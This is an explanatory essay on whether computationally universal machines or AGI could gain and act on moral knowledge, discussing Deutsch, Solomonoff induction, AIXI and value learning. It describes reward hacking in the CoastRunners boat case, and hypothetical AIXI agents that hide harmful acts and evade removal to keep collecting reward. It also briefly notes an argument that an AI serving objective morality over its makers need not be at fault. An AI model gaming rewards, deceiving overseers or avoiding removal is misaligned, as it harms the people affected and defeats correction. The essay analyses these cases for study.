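# Computational universality and the capacity for moral knowledge in artificial systems

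## The question and the distinctions it needs

A machine is computationally universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is limited. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a universal machine or an AGI could come to know right from wrong, and whether that knowledge would make it behave any better.

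One side holds that whatever can learn chemistry can learn ethics. Its best-known defender is the physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) contrasts an AGI with a chess engine. Programmers have improved chess engines by increasingly confining the search to moves likely to end in checkmate, a goal the engine cannot change. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent another game. Any idea would be open to it, and Deutsch sees no reason why an AGI that grew up among decent people should turn against them. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's philosophy, states more bluntly in *Objective Morality II* that morality is as objective a domain as mathematics or physics. His claim does not address whether machines can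 learn morality. The inference from chemistry to ethics requires both that ethics has correct answers and that the learner can find them.

The other side points to programs that pursue a crude target with great skill and no sense of wrong. A standard example, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is a program that the company's researchers trained to play CoastRunners. This boat-racing game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Nobody takes the program for an AGI, and Deutsch would put it with the chess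 engine. The worry is that a much more intelligent system might also pursue a crude target with no sense of wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general claim behind this worry, known as the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

### Three claims in one word

To say that a machine has the "capacity" for moral knowledge may be to say any of these things:

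1. It can acquire moral knowledge.
2. It will acquire moral knowledge as readily as technical knowledge.
3. It will act on the moral knowledge it has.

A trainee doctor has to learn both pharmacology and consent, the requirement that a patient who is able to decide must agree to a treatment before anyone gives it. She can learn both, but not necessarily with equal ease. A blood test may reveal a miscalculated dose the next morning, but if she hurries a frightened patient into signing a form, the patient may thank her and go home, and no laboratory test will reveal the mistake. She might need years longer to see what she did wrong, or she might pick up her seniors' bad habits and believe they are what the rule requires.

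Now suppose that she learns both at the same speed and gets top marks in both. On a night shift, a patient hesitates over a procedure. Explaining it properly would take twenty minutes, and the trainee goes ahead without doing so. She knows this is wrong and does not much care. A slower colleague, who took years to grasp the point of consent, might have explained it. Learning something easily is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for acting on it. The only fixed connection is that she must be able to learn something in order to learn it easily or act on it.

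### Knowing what is wrong and knowing what people condemn

Moral knowledge means knowing what is right or wrong. People easily confuse it with knowing what others call right or wrong. Suppose the trainee's hospital lets students practise intimate examinations on anaesthetised patients without asking them beforehand. If she asks around the wards and finds that nobody there minds, she has learned something true about her colleagues. If she still concludes that the practice is wrong, she is claiming to know something that she did not learn from her survey and that seems to conflict with its results.

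Most people talk as though there were moral truths to know. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares agreeing that an act is right with agreeing that a bomb is safe, because agreement makes neither true. The same applies to feelings, since people think they can discover that their own sincere disapproval of something was a mistake. The difference between what people condemn and what is wrong matters in practice for machines that learn from human writing, which contains an enormous record of what people condemn. Much of the dispute is over whether anything could get from that record to knowledge of what is wrong.

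Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a weaker definition, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. People who compare ethics with physics usually have the stronger definition in mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three ways of denying realism in the thicker sense. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, saying "Stealing money is wrong" amounted to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, which is what an atheist thinks about statements about God's love. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think these facts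 depend on minds, much as a diamond's price, unlike its carbon composition, depends on what people will pay for it.

If realism is false, the question about machines changes depending on which of these views replaces it. If Ayer or the error theorists are right, there is no moral knowledge for humans or machines to acquire. One can still ask whether a machine could take part in moral discussion as well as people do, acquire the attitudes people express in it, and behave acceptably. If the non-objectivists are right, there can still be moral knowledge, just as people can know what a diamond costs even though its price depends on their attitudes. Learning ethics is then largely learning about minds, and one has to specify whose minds count and whether their present attitudes matter or the ones they would hold after reflection. On this view, what people condemn is closer to what is wrong than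 it would be under realism, though the two can still differ.

Moral realism, if true, would not show that a machine can have moral knowledge either. If moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be mistaken about them, so a realist still has to explain how any learner could come to know them.

### Understanding why

A person can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills bases her account of moral understanding on this difference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She starts with a puzzle about testimony. If a friend who knows about animals says that fish feel pain, it is sensible to believe her. If she says only that eating fish is wrong, and gives no reason, many people feel they should think it through for themselves, even though they might gain knowledge by trusting her.

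Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the puzzle by holding that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but does not usually pass on moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong is to judge correctly that it is wrong and for what reason, and to have a set of abilities. Suppose that the trainee judges it wrong to go ahead with a procedure because the patient is able to decide and has not agreed. On Hills's account she understands this if, in the right sort of circumstances, she can:

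1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. reach the verdict when she has only the reason;
4. reach the right verdict in a similar case from the slightly different reason that applies there, for example that the patient did agree, but only because nobody mentioned the alternative treatment;
5. supply the reason when she has only the verdict;
6. supply the right reason for the verdict in the similar case.

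A teacher can tell a trainee the verdict and even the reason for it, but the trainee acquires these abilities through practice, as with swimming. Hills discusses Karen Jones's case of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and recognises gross examples of it but is bad at recognising new and less obvious ones. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, and Hills agrees that people in his position may do well to trust others. Peter can gain knowledge this way, but he still lacks the fourth ability on the list and will misjudge the next case.

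Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, rather than something beyond knowledge. She also argues that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people come to understand by living through something. If Sliwa is right about experience, a machine without any would lack one of the ways people gain moral understanding. Hills answers the general objection that understanding is only knowledge by saying that, whatever we call the thing she describes, it does not pass from speaker to hearer as ordinary knowledge does. This point matters most for judging a machine, because even a very large stock of correct verdicts is not yet the ability to deal with a case outside it.

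### Performance and competence

Moral performance is producing morally acceptable answers or actions for any reason, while moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The classic illustration is Kant's pair of shopkeepers, who both give the right change, one from duty and the other because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. In her terms, he acts rightly, but his act has no moral worth because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right.

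Julia Markovits disagrees about this last shopkeeper. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the patient has a good reason to take it, and Markovits sees no reason why trusted moral advice should be different. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that the moral adviser likewise has something that the person following the advice lacks. The shopkeeper is certainly reliable as long as his adviser is, and Markovits and Hills may agree on what he is like but apply different standards to him.

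A customer gets the same coins whichever shopkeeper serves her. To tell the shopkeepers apart, she would have to change the situation, for instance by sending in a child who cannot count when nobody else is in the shop. Anyone who tests a language model for moral competence faces the same difficulty.

Some writers require more than competence before they credit a machine with morality. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes ethics that designers impose on a system from ethics that belong to it. For a system to have its own ethics, it must work out for itself which principles to follow, intend to do what they require, and be able to revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu compares this distinction to a change in how people spoke about game-playing programs. Observers attributed Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov to brute search and rules its programmers had supplied,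 whereas professional Go players began to study moves that AlphaGo had discovered. By analogy, a system like Deep Blue would show moral conformity, while one like AlphaGo could have a morality of its own.

The comparison is helpful up to a point. AlphaGo found its own strategies, but its designers chose the goal of winning at Go. Lu also denies that present language models reason morally at all, basing this more on how they produce text, by predicting the next word, than on any test of what they can do.

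### Motivation, final goals and reward

Moral motivation is whatever moves someone to do what she judges right. Many beliefs do not by themselves move people to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a person can be sure that an antibiotic would cure a certain infection and not be moved to take it, unless she thinks that she has the infection and wants to get well or thinks that she should. The trainee's beliefs about pharmacology are all of this kind, but philosophers dispute whether her beliefs about consent are.

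Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. Its present-day defenders accept that a stronger desire can outweigh the motive and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists reply that the link is common among human beings but contingent, and most trace it to a separate desire, such as the desire to be a decent person.

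Suppose that a system sorts right acts from wrong ones without error, but the result never affects its behaviour. An externalist can say that it knows what is right and does not care. Many internalists would say that it has not made a moral judgement, and so has no moral knowledge. On their view it uses "wrong" only in inverted commas, like a criminal who tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong" because he wants a lighter sentence.

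Hills's kind of understanding does not close this gap by itself. Howell, one of her critics, observes that a person who learns from testimony that helping the needy is right may know this but feel no urge to help. Hills answers that the same can happen to someone who "just sees" that it is right.

Writers on AI more often speak of goals. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The trainee catches the early train to reach the hospital, and she wants to reach the hospital to treat people. If she wants to treat people for no further reason, treating people is one of her final goals.

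Reward is a narrower, more technical notion. In reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for the boat, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, in return. A training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The word does not imply that the program enjoys anything. Designers choose what earns reward, and they often choose something that is easy to measure and usually goes along with what they want. They may also reward intermediate steps, because a program learns some tasks more easily when its first success comes before the end. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in the boat game as rewards of this type, and observes that they changed the best strategy from finishing the course to going round in circles. Reward hacking is the usual name for scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task.

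A system's final goal can differ from the reward used to train it. Medical students work for marks, and marks shape what they learn, but two students with identical marks may care about different things once they qualify, one about patients and the other about standing in the profession. It is doubtful whether the "goal" of something as simple as the boat program is more than a convenient summary of how it steers. What a system pursues after training becomes a real question for more capable systems, and the reward record alone is not enough to settle it.

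A misaligned system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. This is different from pursuing something wrong. For example, a system that refused to help its user swindle a pensioner would be misaligned with that user. On some views, misalignment need not be a fault. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that if there is an objective morality, one should probably serve it over what human beings happen to want.

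## What universal computation and universal learning guarantee

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step the machine is in one of a fixed number of states and reads one square of the tape. A table of rules specifies, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. One table adds numbers and another sorts names alphabetically. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others. Its tape holds another machine's table, which serves as a program, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine follows the rules in that table and produces the same output as the other machine.

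Turing and the logician Alonzo Church conjectured that no computer can be more powerful than the universal machine, which can compute every function that people would naturally regard as computable. Nobody can prove this conjecture, called the Church-Turing thesis, because "naturally regard" has no mathematical definition, but the evidence for it is good. As Deutsch observed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), computer designers soon reach a point where extra hardware doesn't let a machine compute any more functions, as long as its memory is in effect unlimited.

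The universal machine cannot do some tasks, so if the thesis is true, no computer can do them. The best-known is deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose someone wrote a perfect halt-checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, and the checker would be wrong about that program.

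Deutsch extended the Church-Turing thesis from calculation to physical systems, including brains, by restating it as a principle of physics. Under this principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, that the change depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for the change can be written down in a finite space. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system.

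Turing's machine cannot perfectly simulate every finite system in classical physics, because a classical object has a continuum of possible states and there are too few finite inputs to represent each one separately. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system, given what was then known about how matter interacts. His quantum computer does some tasks faster than Turing's machine but computes no function that Turing's machine cannot. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate a physical system to any desired accuracy, although the simulation may be extremely slow.

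Deutsch later wrote that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. His 1985 paper more cautiously presents the principle as an empirical one, comparable to the laws of thermodynamics, and shows that quantum theory is compatible with it. New physics could still refute the principle. The mathematician Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues mention his proposal in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) as a dissent from a widely accepted conjecture.

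### From brains to programs

Deutsch infers from universality that a program for an AGI must exist. Applied to ethics, the argument goes like this:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can imitate any finite physical system in as much detail as one likes.
3. Brains do moral thinking.
4. So some program does moral thinking.

In a 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch lists things that only a brain can understand, including that there are infinitely many prime numbers and that obeying one's inborn instincts can be morally wrong.

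Anyone who thinks that moral insight comes from an immaterial soul will reject the first premise, and Penrose's physics would threaten the second. The conclusion also does not follow directly from the third premise, because simulating a process does not always reproduce it. Simulating a storm produces no rain, although simulating a calculator does produce real addition. The argument works only if simulating moral thought likewise produces real moral thought.

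A perfect simulation of the trainee doctor's brain would answer every question as she would, including questions nobody has yet thought of asking. It would therefore pass any behavioural test of moral competence that she would pass. A sceptic could then doubt only whether anything inside the simulation understands, and no examiner could settle that from its answers.

The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a machine can acquire moral knowledge, provided that people have any. But it also applies to every brain that has ever existed, so if some program thinks as a conscientious doctor does, another thinks as a poisoner does. Universality gives no reason to expect the first program rather than the second.

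### Which program is running

Universality concerns the programs a machine can run, but the machine's behaviour depends on the program it is running. Similarly, a typewriter can produce a flawless textbook of medical ethics given the right keystrokes, but this does not make it a useful source of advice about consent.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch tells the psychologist Steven Pinker that his own washing machine contains a universal computer. Half a century ago its electronics would have been a custom circuit that could only run washing machines, but programming a general chip has since become cheaper than building a special one. Pinker replies that nobody should try to play video games on it, since manufacturers fix much of what such a chip does. Deutsch agrees that the parts that interact with the outside world will stay specialised, but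 the computation underneath is general. With enough extra memory and time, the chip in a thermostat could in principle run a mind, but as long as it runs the thermostat program, it has no more moral knowledge than a bent metal strip that does the same job.

Deutsch tells Pinker that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but that it has at most an infinitesimal amount of knowledge built in, however large it is. For him, the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he also insists that the person would be the running program, not the computer. So a universal machine could learn ethics only with the right program, which still has to be found. Universality doesn't guarantee that program, since OpenAI's boat-racing program also ran on universal computers.

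Real computers have finite memory, while Turing's machine has an endless tape. Infinitely many programs are too long to fit in any given computer, so strictly speaking no real computer is universal. But a computation that finishes uses only a finite stretch of tape. Deutsch similarly describes his quantum computer as having an infinite memory of which it only ever uses a finite part. If a computation needs more memory, someone can add it, just as people have long extended their own memories with pencil and paper. A brain is finite, so a program that imitates one needs only a finite memory, though perhaps an enormous one.

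Finite memory is a more serious problem for the claim that a person or an AGI could understand anything that can be understood. With enough paper, a patient clerk can carry out any calculation without understanding what it is about. Understanding a difficult case seems to require holding its parts in mind together, and more paper may not help with that. Nobody can wipe and reload a brain either, so it may have blind spots that its owner never discovers. These doubts apply to Deutsch's idea that people are universal explainers, able to create and criticise explanations of anything explicable, but not to the claim that a brain-imitating program exists.

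### A learner for every computable pattern

A universal computer runs any program it is given, whereas a universal learner has to find the right program from data. The learner is closer to what people mean by a machine working out ethics for itself. In 1960, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal learner of this kind, now known as Solomonoff induction.

Suppose the data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. The learner starts with every program that could produce such a string and gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of generating it with n tosses of a fair coin. When a new symbol arrives, the learner discards the programs that got it wrong. It predicts the next symbol by taking a weighted vote among the remaining programs.

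Suppose 0 and 1 have alternated forty times. Two programs that still fit the data are a 20-bit program that alternates forever and a 35-bit program that alternates forty times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the learner predicts that the alternation will continue. If the string turns into 1s instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one has more influence on later predictions.

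If a program 1,000 bits long generates the data, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the string goes on for ever. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true program's weight is 2 to the power of minus 1,000. Each time the learner predicts the wrong symbol, it discards programs with at least half of the voting weight. It never discards the true program, because that program always predicts the right symbol. The total therefore cannot fall below the true program's weight, so it can halve at most 1,000 times.

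The argument works for any computable pattern, whether it comes from planets, fevers or the remarks of doctors. Given enough transcripts of ward meetings, the learner would come to predict which acts doctors condemn and in what words. But the guarantee covers only prediction of the next symbol, so it extends to whether an act really is wrong only if its wrongness affects the symbols the learner receives. It may well do so if moral facts depend on attitudes, as non-objectivists think. A realist has to explain how wrongness would affect those symbols.

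Solomonoff induction is the ideal universal learner, but no computer can run it exactly. Some programs will not yet have printed their next symbol, and the learner would have to determine which of them eventually will and which will run forever without doing so. That would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that one can compute an approximation to the ideal by limiting both the length of the programs and how long each may run. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model to predict internet text also roughly approximates the ideal, and that the approximation improves with scale. They add that their arguments for taking present methods this far are neither complete nor conclusive. No guarantee like the mistake bound is known to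 hold for such models.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling cases "yes" or "no", every learner scores 50 percent on cases it has not seen. This is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which might seem to rule out general learners. Suppose a treatment works or fails for each of three patients, and a learner sees the results for two and has to predict the third. For every pair of results it might have seen, the treatment works for the third patient in one possible world and fails in another. If all these worlds are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time, so studying the first two patients gives no better predictions than tossing a coin.

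The weak point of the no free lunch theorem is its assumption that all worlds are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that this amounts to assuming there is almost nothing to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Most random strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of real datasets, most shrank far more than random labels would.

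They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data about subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images and trained computer-vision networks on them. The networks still learned to predict new cases, although the "images" had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that came from simple formulas, and even untrained language models with random settings showed some of this preference. A single learner that favours simplicity can therefore do well on many seemingly unrelated problems.

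The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner succeeds because of some bias it did not get from the data, but they do not show that a general learner would fail at ethics. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a learning method can be justified only relative to a set of assumptions. A preference for short programs has worked well for images, tables and text, and it might also work for ethics if the right answers follow from a few principles. If they are a patchwork of considerations that nobody can compress, a learner with this preference might settle on a simple theory that is wrong. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues included no moral questions, so they do not show whether the preference would work for ethics.

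### An ideal agent and its reward

Solomonoff's learner only predicts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with a rule for choosing actions. The result, AIXI, is the standard mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as acting in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, minus 1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

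AIXI does not know what its environment is like, so it treats the environment as an unknown program, q. It keeps every program that agrees with all the observations and rewards it has received so far, and weights each by 2 to the minus ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length. If it has only one decision left, it picks the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a)

Here r(q, a) is the reward that would follow action *a* if q were the true environment, and the sum runs over all programs not yet ruled out. When more than one decision remains, AIXI adds up the rewards to the end of its life and assumes that it will choose as well as it can at each later step, much as a chess player does when looking several moves ahead.

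According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Like Solomonoff induction, it is uncomputable, but Hutter reports that a practical approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

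In Hutter's model, the reward r comes from outside, along with the camera image. This matters for ethics because AIXI learns what brings reward in the same way as it learns what brings rain, and its rule doesn't test whether the reward is for something good. Designers could replace the reward with some other measure of how well things are going, but someone would still have to choose that measure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works out the theory for a wide class of such measures.

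Suppose two identical AIXI agents, Anna and Bruno, each run a hospital ward but receive opposite rewards. Anna receives 1 when a patient recovers and 0 when the patient dies, and Bruno receives the reverse. Both first read the same twenty years of hospital records and conclude that the usual dose of a drug saves 90 percent of patients with a certain infection, while ten times that dose saves 5 percent. Anna expects a reward of 0.9 from the usual dose and 0.05 from the overdose, so she gives the usual dose. Bruno expects 0.1 and 0.95, so he gives the overdose. They agree about every fact of physiology, and the programs they rely on differ only in a short instruction that converts a patient's outcome into a reward.

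The records also contain disciplinary hearings, letters of complaint and lectures on medical ethics. Both agents learn from these that doctors condemn poisoning, and they predict equally well what a colleague would say on discovering it. Bruno uses this knowledge to choose deaths that look natural, because if the staff catch him they will remove him from the ward and he will collect no more reward. Teaching him more about what doctors condemn would make him harder to catch.

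Anna is more pleasant to deal with than Bruno, but her reason for treating patients well is not that it is right. If a patient who is able to decide refuses a treatment that would save him, her rule requires her to find a way to give it anyway, and to hide it if that protects her future rewards. She knows as well as Bruno does that doctors condemn this. In the report's terms, her moral performance is good when what helps patients recover is also decent treatment, but the example gives no reason to think she has moral competence.

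Anna and Bruno read the records before they began to act, which matters because an AIXI agent looks for information only when it expects the information to increase its reward. Once they have wards of their own, they will investigate and learn different things, and neither is sure to learn everything relevant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI does not explore enough and can keep the bias of its initial weights forever. Those weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and for some languages the results are absurd. With the "dogmatic prior" in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AIXI follows an arbitrary routine as long as it expects a little reward from it, because it expects any departure to be disastrous. An agent that has to act to learn therefore has a weaker guarantee than a Solomonoff predictor,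 which only observes, although extra exploration can help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that the ability to learn every computable pattern must, by itself, produce good behaviour. Hutter lists as an open question whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or would be egoists, psychopaths or killers, and he expects much to depend on their upbringing. Deutsch would object that AIXI is the wrong model of a mind. In his Oxford Martin School essay, he compares treating an AGI as a machine that turns rewards and punishments into ideas with treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. If he is right that a real general intelligence can revise any of its goals, AIXI shows little about what an AGI would do. But an argument that it can revise them needs more than universal learning, because AIXI already has that.

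### Reading values off behaviour

A designer who does not trust herself to write down the right reward might let the machine learn it by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning methods do this by looking for the reward that would explain people's behaviour.

People make mistakes, however, so the machine has to work out both what a person wants and how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), call the first the reward and the second the planner, which includes all her rationality and biases. They prove that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

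Suppose that a machine watches a doctor whose patients sometimes hesitate before a procedure. She can explain it again or go ahead, and she always explains. Here are three ways to account for this:

| How she chooses | Value to her of explaining | Value to her of going ahead | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher value | +1 | −1 | Explains |
| Takes the option with the lower value | −1 | +1 | Explains |
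| Explains whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Explains |

A doctor might be rational and want her patients to understand, anti-rational and want to hurry them but fail every time, or indifferent and want nothing. Watching her for longer does not show which account is true, because all three predict the same action in every case. Asking her does not show it either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a thoroughly anti-rational doctor who wanted to hurry her patients would say that she wanted them to understand.

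Which account is true matters a great deal for a machine that tries to help, though not for one that only predicts. A competent machine that adopts the anti-rational account will rush the doctor's patients through, because on that account this is what she wants. In general, any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about agents that have no information about the true reward. Whatever such an agent does, there is some possible reward for which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could bring.

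The paper's surprising result is that a preference for simplicity does not remove the silly accounts, even though it rescues ordinary learning from the no-free-lunch theorems. Any account of the doctor contains enough information to work out what she does, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. But a few extra instructions can turn that description into a silly account: "she does this, and wants nothing", "she wants to do exactly this, and succeeds", or "she wants to avoid doing exactly this, and fails". These accounts are therefore close to the shortest possible.

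The true account is probably longer, because it has to contain the details of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the true account gives another account of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

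It is a theorem that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite, assuming a reasonable programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the true account is longer than the silly ones is a conjecture, which they support by pointing to the intricacy of human bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of it.

The paper connects its result with David Hume's observation that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. In this result, the "ought" is only what one person wants. A machine that knew exactly what the doctor wanted would still not know whether she was right to want it. It might also learn by some other route that patients deserve an explanation, even if it could not tell what she wanted. The theorem therefore rules out one way of learning values, in which a machine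 watches what people do and infers their values using only a preference for simplicity. It does not show that moral truth is unlearnable.

The theorem applies to people too, yet they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Anyone who sees a locked-out man hunting for his keys assumes he wants to get in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. A machine that had these assumptions could learn a great deal about what people want.

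Researchers have tried several assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often, with probabilities set by a fixed formula. If explaining is worth one unit more to the doctor than going ahead without explaining, she will explain about 73 percent of the time. If it is worth one unit less, she will explain about 27 percent of the time. The machine can tell these cases apart by counting how often she explains. But the assumption fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If the doctor stops explaining at the end of every night shift because she is tired, the machine will wrongly infer that she stops caring about consent at that hour.

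Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with this by building in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the near future, and inferring the person's preferences and biases together. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and lets it adapt until it fits someone who errs systematically. Both methods give the machine some information about which actions are likely to be mistakes. A machine trained on human writing will have been trained on millions of such judgements. But treating them as evidence of what people want, and not just as more behaviour to predict, already involves a normative assumption.

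## Deutsch's argument that any general intelligence could know right from wrong

Deutsch thinks that an AGI would be a person and could learn right from wrong as other people do. Universal computation alone does not get him this far, since he agrees that it guarantees only that a suitable program exists. He adds a theory of what the program would have to do, which he takes largely from the philosopher Karl Popper. Parts of the argument appear in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, and in several long interviews. Together they come to this:

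1. Thinking is computation, so a suitably programmed computer can think whatever a human brain can think, given enough speed and memory.
2. People are universal explainers, which means that they can create and criticise explanations of anything explicable. This ability has no partial form, so a mind that has it for one subject has it for all of them.
3. Moral ideas are explanations, or depend on explanations, and people can criticise them like any others.
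4. A mind that creates explanations must be able to revise its goals as well as its theories.
5. So an AGI would be a person, with the same capacity for moral knowledge as human beings.

If the argument is sound, an AGI can acquire moral knowledge, but it might never do so, just as a person might never learn a language they are capable of learning. Brett Hall has often said that he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that nothing about Hall's brain prevents this, but that Hall will never want it enough to go through the learning.

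The argument does not imply that ethics would be easy to learn. Deutsch also told Patel that someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much more than English before he could understand quantum computers. An AGI whose first ideas all came from trading shares might have to learn as much before it understood consent.

The argument from brains to programs provides most of the support for the first premise, but some people suspect that love or moral feeling needs special hardware. Deutsch replies that any such part of the brain affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial part that sent the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would do the same job, so someone born without the natural part could feel love once surgeons had installed the artificial one. By the same reasoning, engineers could give an AGI whatever people use to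 tell right from wrong, but they would have to know what that was and decide to include it. The first premise therefore supports the claim that some AGI could know right from wrong, and Deutsch needs the second premise to extend the claim to every AGI.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper held that people create knowledge by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess, not by deriving it from observations. Deutsch thinks even imitation works this way. Suppose a prehistoric child watches her father cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To make a fire herself, with different wood on a different day, she has to guess what he is trying to achieve and what each action contributes. If she guesses that the groove is a decoration, she cannot explain why he fills it with kindling, which is a reason to drop the guess.

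Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations like the child's. He contrasts it with Bayesian updating, which adjusts a learner's confidence in the hypotheses it already has but does not invent new ones. Solomonoff's ideal learner avoids this objection by starting with every computable hypothesis. A real learner considers only a tiny fraction of them, so it still needs a way to find the right one.

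Explanations also let a mind skip steps. Evolution can turn limbs into wings only through small changes, each of which has to leave an animal that can survive. An aeronautical engineer can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building anything. Deutsch gives this example in *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with the investor and podcaster Naval (2024), where he uses "universality" to mean the ability to reach any idea and criticise it.

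### Whether creativity can be partial

Patel offered Deutsch a possible counterexample. A cat that wants to get through a closed door may climb on to a worktop and jump at the handle, even though it has never seen another cat do this. It seems to have guessed how the door works and tested the guess. If cats have limited creativity, human creativity might also be limited, though less so.

Deutsch thinks a cat runs a sophisticated program encoded in its genes. A wolf chasing a rabbit has to find its way through a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before, but another wolf in the same place would do the same thing. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no program for temporarily making matters worse to get out. People can tell a story about a wolf, which no animal can do.

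Deutsch may well be right about cats, but that rules out only one candidate for partial creativity. For his moral argument to work, he has to rule out a mind that can invent new physics but cannot form or criticise a new moral idea.

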